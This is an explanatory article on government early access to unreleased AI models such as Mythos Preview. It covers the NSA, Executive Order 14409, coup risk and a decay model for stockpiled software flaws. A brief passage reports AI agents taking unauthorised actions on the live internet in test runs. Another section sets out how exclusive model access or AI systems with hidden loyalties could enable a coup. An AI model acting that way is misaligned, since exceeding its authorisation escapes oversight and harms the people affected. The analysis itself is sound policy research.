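# Early government access to unreleased AI models and the concentration of power

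## What early access is and who has it

Early access is a government body's use of an AI model, or of what the model has found, before the developer releases it to others. The best-known case dates from April 2026. The AI company Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public and let only around 40 organisations use it, 12 of which it named. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that one of the unnamed organisations was the US National Security Agency (NSA), even though the NSA's parent, the Department of Defense, was then fighting Anthropic in court. Axios relied on anonymous sources and could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model; most other users were searching their own systems for weaknesses. Reuters could not verify the story at the time (*US security agency is using Anthropic's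 Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026), but later reporting on the NSA's use of Mythos models supports it.

Mythos Preview was a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at the time. For some weeks the NSA could use the model, while most of the people and companies whose software it could attack could not. A government's head start is the time between its first use of a capability and when others get it. People disagree about whether such head starts turn into lasting power over citizens, companies and other states, partly because "access" covers very different arrangements.

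"Release" can also mean different levels of access. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it started with a limited set of organisations and promised the model to paying customers within days. It kept the strongest hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Subscribers and trusted testers may therefore both use Astra but have access to different capabilities, so it is safer to measure a head start by capability than by product name.

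### Forms of access

*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, Defense One, 2026) points out that an agency with "access" might be using a model through a service the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, or using it to test the security of classified networks. These arrangements differ in whose computers run the model, what the model will refuse to do, and who can withdraw access.

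The simplest form of access is a company-run service. Agency staff send requests to a model on the developer's computers, much as any customer does, and the developer can in principle log the requests, block some of them or close the account. OpenAI offers its Daybreak Blue model for finding software vulnerabilities to every verified US government entity, including local and tribal governments. An agency that relies on such a service can lose access to it. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost the use of Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, as DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The loss resulted from a dispute over export controls between Anthropic and the administration, so the administration had in effect cut off one of its own agencies. It later lifted the restrictions.

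An agency can avoid some of that dependence by running a copy of the model on a government network. In May 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A developer can see much less of what happens there than on its own servers. President Trump's June directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires the military and intelligence agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without federal knowledge and approval. It also requires them to set up exchanges for sharing models across separate secure networks, so a model that one agency obtains may reach others.

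An agency may also receive a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Developers train their public models to refuse many requests for help with hacking or weapons, and they add filters. If the agency's version has fewer of these restrictions, its advantage can outlast the public release, because its version will do work that the public one refuses.

The fullest form of access is having the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer, retrain it, remove its refusals and copy it. A copy on a government network has to include the weights in some form, but contracts or technical locks may stop the agency from altering or moving them. Open-weight models largely lack such restrictions because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify.

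Finally, an agency can have access only to a model's findings. The executive order of June 2026 created a channel for this, a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its job is to coordinate scanning for software flaws, confirm the flaws and distribute patches in order of priority. An official there can learn of a serious flaw without using the model that found it. Knowing about the flaw may be more useful than having the model to someone who wants to break into a particular system.

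### Testing access and operational use

Testing access is early access given only to measure what a model can do and how safe it is. Operational use means an agency uses the model for its own work, such as hacking, code-breaking, analysis or defence. Although the definitions are distinct, the two can look identical in practice.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model can find unknown flaws in a widely used piece of software. The evaluator gives the model the software, lets it search, and checks whether the flaws it reports are real. This produces a score. If the software is a commercial product rather than one built for the test, a successful run also produces a working way into every computer that runs it. The evaluator uses the same account, model and instructions in both cases. The differences are the choice of target and what the staff do with the output, which they can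 report to the manufacturer, file, or use.

The NSA's reported work with Mythos is hard to classify as either testing or operational use. Officials described it to the New York Times as experimental, according to Defense One, yet it included evaluating the model's ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a claim that the agency was using the model in offensive operations, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency.

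Governments have sound reasons to involve intelligence agencies in testing. A serious test of hacking ability needs a version of the model with weak safeguards, because testers who meet a refusal learn little about what the model could do for an attacker who got past it. The test also needs people who know how real intrusions work, and in most governments many of them work for intelligence agencies. Excluding all of them would make the tests worse. But including them gives the people best placed to use the model in real operations access to a version with few refusals, and calling that access "testing" does not by itself prevent such use.

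### The agencies and their agreements

The NSA's two missions are to spy on foreign communications and to protect US government systems that handle national security work. An unpatched flaw in common software helps the agency spy, while patching it helps protect those systems.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, is the civilian testing body. It runs no spying or hacking operations. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps hospitals, banks and utilities defend theirs. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests frontier models and publishes some of what it finds. In August 2026, it disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised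 actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (Nextgov/FCW, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). According to Axios, the NSA's British counterparts have acknowledged that they get access to Mythos through AISI.

Formal early access in the United States began as testing. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and later renegotiated them to match CAISI's new directives, as PYMNTS reported in *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication, the changes were meant to fit the agreements to the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

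NIST's announcement that day, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across government may take part, and an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. The purposes NIST lists include voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of "the state of international AI competition", the second of which is closer to intelligence gathering than to safety.

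NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased. PYMNTS took all of these to be evaluations before release, but NIST's wording is less clear, because the sentence before the figure also mentions assessments after release. Either way, CAISI regularly had early access to frontier models before the White House wrote any general rule on the subject. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

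Only a few government offices have early access. DiMolfetta reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) that CISA got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June, roughly two months after the first report of the NSA's use, and that the White House had still not settled how CISA should use it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached federal customers through the company's government-approved enterprise service in August, a month after its public release. NSPM-11 calls for faster purchasing so that the national security workforce can catch up with what the public can use. This weakens the claim that the state as a whole has a lead, but a spy agency can still have one while civilian defenders wait for access.

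### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and section 3 contains the rules on early access.

This section of the order gives three cabinet members 60 days to act: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War working through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security working through CISA's director. The Commerce Secretary, working through NIST's director, has only a consulting role. The order never mentions CAISI, which had done most of the formal testing until then.

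Clause (a) requires a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Because hacking ability is the only criterion, a model that was exceptional at designing pathogens or analysing intercepted messages but poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

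Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework in three parts. Under (b)(i), developers can ask the government whether a model meets the threshold, including while the model is still under development. Under (b)(ii), they can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them "to other trusted partners". Under (b)(iii), they can work with the government to choose those partners, the organisations that receive a covered model before general release.

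Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model. The public gets it later, and the order doesn't limit how much later. Much press coverage gets this wrong. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, writes that companies submit models up to 30 days before "public release". Washington Technology, in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), writes of "pre-public access", and CBS News uses similar words in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

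OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 and to the public on 9 July, 13 days later. If the government had received the model the full 30 days before the partners, it would have had access 43 days before the public. For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release, the partner stage had no fixed end. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer may offer a week or nothing. The clause also doesn't specify whether the government must give up the model when the period ends.

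Clause (b)(ii) does not describe the access as being for testing. Its place after (b)(i) suggests a wider purpose, since a developer learns under (b)(i) whether a model qualifies and (b)(ii) covers access to models that do. The text does not rule out the government using the 30 days for further safety tests, for patching its own networks or for operations. It does make the access "subject to" appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Of these, only "use" offers a basis for a rule about what an agency may do with a model.

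Washington Technology reported that an earlier outline of the order, which Nextgov/FCW saw, gave the government 90 days. The White House postponed the signing by about two weeks after companies objected to overregulation, and the final order shortened the period to 30 days.

Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. An article in the legal journal Just Security argues that the administration conceded little with this clause, because it could not lawfully have created such a scheme without a statute authorising it. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads the clause as a real refusal of licensing, but adds that clause (a) creates the benchmark that a licensing system would need.

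The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives the harshest reading, calling the framework voluntary "in name only". It bases this on the government's conduct rather than the framework's wording. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them away from the public. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners and said the government had asked it to. These events are clearer evidence of pressure on companies than of a licensing system, since OpenAI agreed to a request and clause (c) still stands. For early access, the distinction may not matter much, because a developer that fears the consequences of refusing will probably hand over the model.

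### The August 2026 framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but declined to publish it. The tests and thresholds are classified, though Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, while companies that were not invited did not learn what was in it.

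Outsiders know only what they have heard, directly or secondhand, from people who attended. In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios expected rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. This list closely matches the wording of the order but omits the word "use". The journalist may simply have shortened the list, but outsiders can't check without the text. Axios also could not learn who counts as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one.

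*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ramkumar, 2026), describes a programme that covers only those frontier models that are closed, American and have state-of-the-art hacking ability. That most likely means models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. Open-weight models from US companies are exempt. On the day the White House told developers about this exemption, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that the administration wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI.

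When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone can download them at once, so an agency that first sees the model that day has no head start. It may still have more computing power and better-trained staff. A developer could show an agency an open-weight model before publishing it, but this programme exempts such models.

The framework had still not been published by 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what was unknown about it, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

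### "All the models"

On 27 August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He added that the agency would take advantage of that access, and that many conversations with frontier model companies were under way. According to Defense One, the remarks were among the clearest public signs that the NSA was dealing directly with the main developers.

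In these remarks, Kosiba did not name the companies, list the models the NSA already uses or disclose whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. The remarks also did not establish that the 30-day programme was running, or that any model had gone through it. "Access" could mean an account on a company's servers or a copy of the weights on the NSA's own machines. "All" goes well beyond Executive Order 14409, which covers only models above the hacking threshold, and the August framework, which leaves out open-weight models. Wanting every model also does not necessarily mean wanting each one before its release. An agency could buy each product on the day it went on sale and have no head start.

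## The argument that early access concentrates power

Critics of early access fear that an agency like the NSA can use its head start to gain power that it keeps after everyone else gets the model. Defenders answer that without early access, a government would know less than the companies it regulates and move more slowly than the hackers it has to stop.

### What counts as power concentration

Power becomes concentrated when the ability to decide or coerce shifts lastingly to fewer people and the checks on them weaken. A state can become more capable without concentrating power. For example, a tax office might use AI to process returns in a day instead of a month. If courts, auditors and journalists can scrutinise the office as well as before, its leaders are no less constrained.

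A shortage of staff is a check on government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, studies how a small group could use AI to seize a state. It points out that governments often hold legal powers they lack the people to use fully. Cheap AI labour would let leaders use those powers, for instance by enforcing a neglected law only against opponents. They could do this without passing any new law or abolishing any court.

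A coup is a seizure of power by force or the threat of force, and Forethought counts more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010. Power can also concentrate slowly and lawfully. In an interview that Qureshi wrote up, Hadshar argued that AI could concentrate power in this way without a coup. Hadshar doubted that checks and balances that evolved over centuries, at human speed, would still work if a few people had vast, fast AI workforces.

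In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar uses a much more demanding definition, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Even a coup in the most powerful country would not meet it, since no single government makes all those decisions today. Early access in 2026 falls far short of it, but an agency can still gain lasting and poorly checked power over some people, which the milder definition covers.

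AI companies can concentrate power too. When a government obtains a company's model, some power may pass from the company's executives to officials. Whether that makes power more concentrated depends on how many people hold it afterwards and whom they answer to.

The definition works differently between states because a foreign government has no court or committee with authority over the NSA. Its main check on the agency is its own defences. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that the laws and norms between states are voluntary and that no overarching authority enforces them. So for a foreign government, almost any lasting gain in the NSA's hacking ability shifts power, however well Congress supervises the agency.

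### Four premises

The argument against early access can be set out in four premises:

1. An agency gets an important AI capability before others do.
2. The head start leaves the agency with something that outlasts it.
3. The agency, or whoever directs it, can use what is left against citizens, domestic rivals or other states.
4. Those who should check the agency cannot see or stop this in time.

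If all four premises hold for the same capability, the conclusion follows almost by definition. All four are empirical, although the third also depends on what the law allows, and people can disagree about what "in time" means in the fourth. Whether the result would be bad is a separate moral question, and someone might accept a less accountable NSA in exchange for safety from hostile states. Because the argument needs every premise, modest doubts add up. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure that all four hold.

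The argument's best-supported claim is that an agency gets capabilities early, as the NSA did with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's staff had the model before the NSA did, and the company's other chosen users had it at about the same time.

It is less certain whether any advantage outlasts the head start. Access to the model itself soon loses much of its value. DiMolfetta reported in August that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had introduced a growing family of models with similar capabilities. The things an agency obtains with the model could last longer. It might copy a database, leave a hidden way back into a network, or find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. These gains last for very different lengths of time.

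The NSA's job includes spying on foreign states, so it can use such gains against them. Whether it can use them against citizens depends more on data and law. In September David Imbordino, head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, said it was looking at how to use AI to "triage so much more" of what it collects, which includes intercepted foreign communications, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). Kosiba has said that a human will always check that the agency's use of AI complies with the law. Officials also said in May that a planned contract with Anthropic would keep the company's model off Americans' data, and that the White House wanted to use the contract as a template for other companies, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. These are real limits, but the agency itself would do much of the checking. There is even less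 evidence about use against domestic rivals. Reporting on the NSA's work with Mythos describes foreign networks and the government's own, not political opponents.

An episode from June shows that outside checks exist but may reveal little. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One (2026) reports that a US official later told a journalist at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a test of the security of internal networks. The accounts may be compatible, because such a test consists of trying to break in. The director did brief the senator, which counts against the argument's premise. But the public still has two official versions of what happened and no way to choose between them, even though Warner is among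 the legislators best placed to know what the NSA does.

Other members of Congress know less. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about "reports" of the halt to CAISI's publications (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He was apparently relying on the press for news about a federal testing body.

Secrecy of this kind can grow without anyone planning to abuse it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, borrows the term "securitisation" from security studies. It means recasting an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and letting fewer people make decisions, outside the usual debate, disclosure and oversight. RUSI sees familiar signs of this in how officials talk about frontier AI. Because these models' hacking abilities are dangerous, officials can make an honest case for secrecy, but that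 secrecy also makes the officials harder to supervise.

### Exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the most developed account of where this could lead. They treat exclusive access, in which a few people can use powerful AI capabilities that everyone else lacks, as one of three developments that would make coups easier. The other two are AI workforces that obey a single leader and AI systems with hidden loyalties. Both require institutions such as the army to have adopted AI widely, while exclusive access does not. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same capabilities, rival groups could keep one another in check and a small group would still find it hard to take over a country.

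Access could narrow in two stages. First, the number of leading AI projects might shrink because of rising costs, because one project pulls ahead by using AI to speed up its own research, or because a government merges the projects for security. Then access could narrow inside the projects that remain, in roughly the following way:

1. Models become dangerous enough that developers withhold their strongest abilities from the public and even from many employees.
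2. The people at the top ask for an exemption. A chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, on grounds such as productivity or legal liability, while a head of state or military leader could demand access on grounds of national security.
3. Employees who object find it hard to refuse.
4. AI systems take over the work of human researchers, so fewer people see what the best models can do.
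5. The few who still have access conceal how capable the models are.

Forethought explicitly mentions the absence of monitoring only for chief executives, and says that officials could make demands "similarly". The point plausibly extends to officials, because an agency doing classified work can easily justify keeping a company's staff from reading its requests. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a head of state centralises AI development on security grounds and gains sole use of a huge AI workforce. The leader uses it to win elections, watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively, then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers.

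The argument concerns AI far more advanced than that of 2025, when the paper appeared. The authors assume that companies could run millions of copies of systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They write that the risk of a coup would rise notably only with "capabilities far beyond those we see today".

By late 2026, hacking ability had advanced furthest towards what the paper describes, and developers had responded by restricting access, as the paper's first step predicts. Officials had also made demands on security grounds. The Defense Department wanted authority to put Anthropic's technology to "any lawful use", and when the company would not relax some of its safeguards, the department designated it a supply-chain risk. A judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, DiMolfetta reported, and the contract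 planned in May left out the phrase "any lawful use". The department was asking for freedom from the company's rules, which falls well short of sole or unmonitored use.

Other parts of the argument don't yet match current conditions. Several companies have models of similar strength, so no single project has the commanding lead that the worst scenarios require. Armies still consist mainly of people, who can refuse orders. 80,000 Hours also lists forces that could keep power spread out. Commercial competition could keep giving consumers better models, and cheaper ways to build capable systems would let more companies compete.

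But a fixed head start may matter more as AI progress speeds up. Forethought observed that companies were already using models internally for months before release, and argued that a delay of that length could become an enormous gap in capability once AI accelerates AI research. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 would then give the government a larger advantage, even if the order stayed the same.

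### Whether Mythos should change the estimate

Before Mythos, Davidson estimated about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, according to the episode notes of The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. The May 2026 forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argues that Mythos makes some routes to a coup more plausible, but gives no revised estimate. Its main reason is that Mythos reduces the number of people and the expertise needed to disrupt important computer systems. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

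The post describes a less dramatic route than Forethought's. A small group gets early or privileged access to a model that can hack, and uses it to find weaknesses in politically important infrastructure. It then times a disruption to coincide with a disputed election, a constitutional crisis or a succession struggle. Institutions lose the ability to coordinate, and the public loses trust in them. The group uses its existing contacts in politics, the bureaucracy or the security services to claim authority. Defenders struggle because they have weaker tools and see less of what is going on. The post argues that Mythos makes the stages up to the timed disruption more plausible.

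That leaves the hardest part of a coup, getting people to obey, about as hard as before. One reply to the post draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who treats coups as coordination problems. Soldiers and officials tend to join the side they expect to win, so a plotter has to make success look inevitable. Controlling a radio station once helped with that, and the reply suggests that controlling a uniquely powerful model could too. A company's sole possession of such a model could end in three ways: someone in or seeking power takes control of the model, the company itself tries to seize power, or others get equivalent models. On this view, the pressure on the company grows the longer it keeps the model closed.

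The replies also give a reason to update less: determined young hackers with ordinary tools can already break into important systems, and the software flaw seldom decides the outcome. If that is right, a better tool for finding flaws would not remove the main obstacle. Another commenter expected the first AI-enabled takeovers to happen in "rogue countries", and the discussion that followed pointed to places with weak state capacity, a few critical digital systems and poor civilian control of the army. The United States has much stronger institutions than such places.

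Mythos supports a higher estimate of the risk of sabotage during a political crisis, and a smaller increase, if any, in the estimated risk of a successful coup in an established democracy. A government's early access matters most at the stage when a group seeking power already has contacts inside the state. Officials in a security agency would start with those contacts, which outsiders would have to build.

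The post's main concern was companies, because in May Anthropic was choosing which organisations could use Mythos to defend themselves. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The power to choose had moved from the developers towards the White House, but it was no more open to outside scrutiny.

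### The case for early access

If governments were refused early access, the company that built the model would still have the capability, as would any customers it chose, and voters cannot remove its executives or customers. Anthropic used its own criteria to choose partners for defensive work with Mythos. By most accounts it acted responsibly, but no law required it to, and a less careful company might have the best model next time. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* describes a report warning that Western governments increasingly depend on private AI companies for security capabilities.

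Defenders would also start late. They need time to search their systems, write patches and install them, and an attacker needs only one flaw they missed. By the second half of May 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* described as similar to Mythos Preview. A government that waited for public release would have had no time to patch its systems before hackers could use the model to attack them. If the Mythos test Warner described found even a fraction of the weaknesses he mentioned, it was far better for the NSA to find them than for a foreign service to.

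Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued in May that the NSA should have access to the most capable hacking tools, saying "it would be insane not to do that" (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). Himes belongs to the opposition and helps oversee the agency, so this was not the administration defending its own powers. But he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department and said that people "across the government" should be looking at these capabilities. His argument therefore supports giving the NSA access, but not exclusive access.

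An elected government that cannot test a model also has to rely on the developer's claims when regulating it. It may miss a serious danger or overreact to an exaggerated one. Anthropic disputed the June export controls but had to comply, according to Fortune (2026). The government could coerce an AI company whether or not it understood the company's models, but good testing would at least give it better grounds for deciding when to.

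Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reach a similar conclusion from the opposite worry. They regard company executives, along with heads of state and military officials, as likely coup plotters, and they want governments to build enough technical skill in the executive and legislative branches to oversee AI companies. Forethought objects to any single party, whether a company or a government office, having sole access to dangerous capabilities. It recommends sharing them with several independent parties, such as auditors, AI safety institutes and representatives of both branches. For hacking capabilities, it would give access first to those who secure critical systems, with several parties watching to make sure they patch flaws rather than exploit them.

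One weakness in the claim that government access checks companies is that the two may become allies. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that exclusive procurement and land deals between the US government and the largest AI companies already keep power among a few players. An agency that depends on a company's models has reason to protect the company, which in turn has reason to please the agency if it wants government contracts. Access makes officials better informed, but it checks a company only if they are willing to act against their supplier.

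### One office or three

Suppose two states receive the same unreleased model 60 days before the public. The first gives it to a single intelligence office, while the second gives it on the same day to its intelligence agency, the staff of a legislative committee and an independent tester. Both governments can find weaknesses in their own networks, and neither has to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do. The need for early access is therefore no reason to prefer the first state's arrangement.

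Suppose the model finds 100 serious flaws in software that ministries, hospitals and newspapers all use. In the first state, the office reports 80 to the manufacturers and keeps 20 for spying. No one outside the office knows about the 20. In the second state, the tester runs the model on the same software and finds, say, 15 of those 20, because separate searches find some but not all of the same flaws. The tester reports the 15, which leaves the agency with five. The committee staff have also tried the model, so when the agency's director tells them that it broke into a network in hours, they can ask what kind of network it was and how much help the model had.

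Sharing access, as the second state does, makes it harder to hoard flaws in common software and easier to judge official claims, but it does much less to prevent targeted abuse. The agency could use the model to find flaws in an obscure program that only one opposition party uses, and the tester would probably never check that program. Overseers also could not use a second copy of the model to learn what the agency does with intercepted messages, because the danger there comes from the data. They would need records of what the agency did.

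Giving several bodies access also has drawbacks. Each new recipient is another place where a spy could steal the model or an employee could leak findings, and three bodies may take longer to agree on an urgent response. For the most dangerous capabilities, these drawbacks could be reason enough not to share access. Forethought itself says that states should not share military capabilities widely, though it wants several government bodies to oversee their development and use. Limiting access to a single office is easiest to justify when theft would be catastrophic and the work is short, and even then someone outside the office could review what it did.

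The United States does not exactly match either case. The NSA has early access to models, but CAISI also tests them before release. CAISI has only about 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year, according to CNN. Some officials wanted to route the testing through the NSA, while others told CNN that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits the centre with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but notes that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it.

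CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*), has also become less independent. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). According to an Associated Press story published a month later in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The centre also had no permanent leader (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The tester and the spy agency thus both answer to the president, and a congressional committee that wants to know what an unreleased model can do has to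 ask them or the developer.

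## How long a head start lasts

An agency that gets a model 30 days before the public can gain advantages that the public release does not by itself end. These are a stock of unfixed software flaws, a foothold inside someone else's network, data the agency has copied or decrypted, and skills or tools its staff developed using the model.

### What a short lead can leave behind

To use a flaw, an agency needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Even before modern AI, a month was often enough to write one. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined 207 exploits from a private group of vulnerability researchers. After finding a usable flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit, and it finished 71% of its exploits within 31 days.

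A stock of flaws loses value as manufacturers issue patches and users install them. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) point out that users and organisations often wait months or longer before installing a patch. Some flaws are never patched. In the RAND data, 13 of the 207 exploits worked on products that nobody maintained any more, and Ablon and Bogart call the flaws behind them "immortal". If a rival state finds a flaw and also keeps it secret, the agency can still use it, but so can the rival.

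An intruder can keep access to a system after the flaw that let them in is patched. Ablon and Bogart distinguish an exploit, which gets an intruder into a system, from an implant, which keeps the intruder there. Fixing the flaw stops others from getting in the same way but leaves the implant running. The intruder loses access when defenders find and remove the implant or replace the system. Once a model is public, defenders can use it to search for intruders, but they first have to suspect a break-in.

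Patching doesn't protect data that has already left the network. How long that data stays useful depends on what it is. A password may be useless the next day, while a list of a journalist's sources could be dangerous for decades. Similarly, better encryption protects new messages but not those an agency has already stored and later learned to read. The agency keeps its advantage for as long as the data is useful unless it deletes the data, which outsiders can rarely confirm.

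Skill and tools are the least visible gains, and an agency can acquire them without breaking into anything. Staff learn which jobs a model does well, write software around it and work out how to run it on secure networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* describes a joint task force of the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking command, that is working on running models on such networks. The advantage shrinks as others learn the same things, staff leave and new models make old tools unnecessary. But software that gives a model its targets and checks its results will probably work with the next model too, so one head start can make the next more productive.

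### A decay model for a stock of flaws

Flaws are the easiest of these gains to measure. Suppose an agency starts with S₀ flaws, and that manufacturers fix them or others find them at a steady yearly rate λ (lambda). The number left after t years is

S(t) = S₀·e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. The average flaw lasts 1/λ years, and half the stock is gone after about 0.693/λ years. The rate λ is not the percentage lost in a year, and it can be greater than 1.

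Of 1,000 secret flaws, about 865 would remain after a year at λ = 0.145, and the half-life would be about 4.8 years. At λ = 2, about 135 would remain, and the half-life would be about four months. The low rate comes from Ablon and Bogart's data, which ends in 2016. The high rate is an assumption, equivalent to AI cutting the average life of a secret flaw to six months.

Ablon and Bogart got their rate from 127 exploits for which they knew when the group had found the flaw. They used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use when some patients outlive the study, because many of the flaws were still secret when the data ended. They estimated an average life of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years. If the average is within that interval, between 831 and 893 of 1,000 flaws would still be secret after a year. The steady-rate model fits the data reasonably well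 but understates early losses. A quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years, while the model predicts that this would take about two years.

Critics and supporters of stockpiling have often quoted a lower figure from the same study. Ablon and Bogart divided their data into one-year periods and calculated the share of the stock that outsiders had found and disclosed by the end of each. The median was 5.76%, whereas λ = 0.145 implies a loss of about 13.5% a year. The two calculations use different sets of exploits, and a median over good and bad years can differ a lot from a fitted average.

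Herr and colleagues thought 5.76% was too low. They collected 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that 12.7% had at least two independent finders. The share ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android, excluding OpenSSL, which had only 57 records. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

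A separate RAND study, based on public records of known flaws, gives average life spans of 1,115 and 1,078 days for flaws in two categories of IT infrastructure. The table converts these results to the terms of the decay model. The conversions are rough because the studies counted different things and none followed a real agency's stock.

| Basis for the rate | λ | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years |
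|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median yearly loss of 5.76% | 0.059 | 942 | 743 |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 0.114 | 892 | 565 |
| Ablon and Bogart, average life of 6.9 years | 0.145 | 865 | 484 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 0.247 | 781 | 291 |
| RAND, average life of 1,115 days | 0.327 | 721 | 195 |
| Assumed fast rate | 2 | 135 | 0 |

By these numbers, the findings of the two 2017 studies are closer than the dispute over them suggests, because the loss implied by RAND's average life falls between the Chrome and Android figures. At all the historical rates, most of the stock remains intact after a year.

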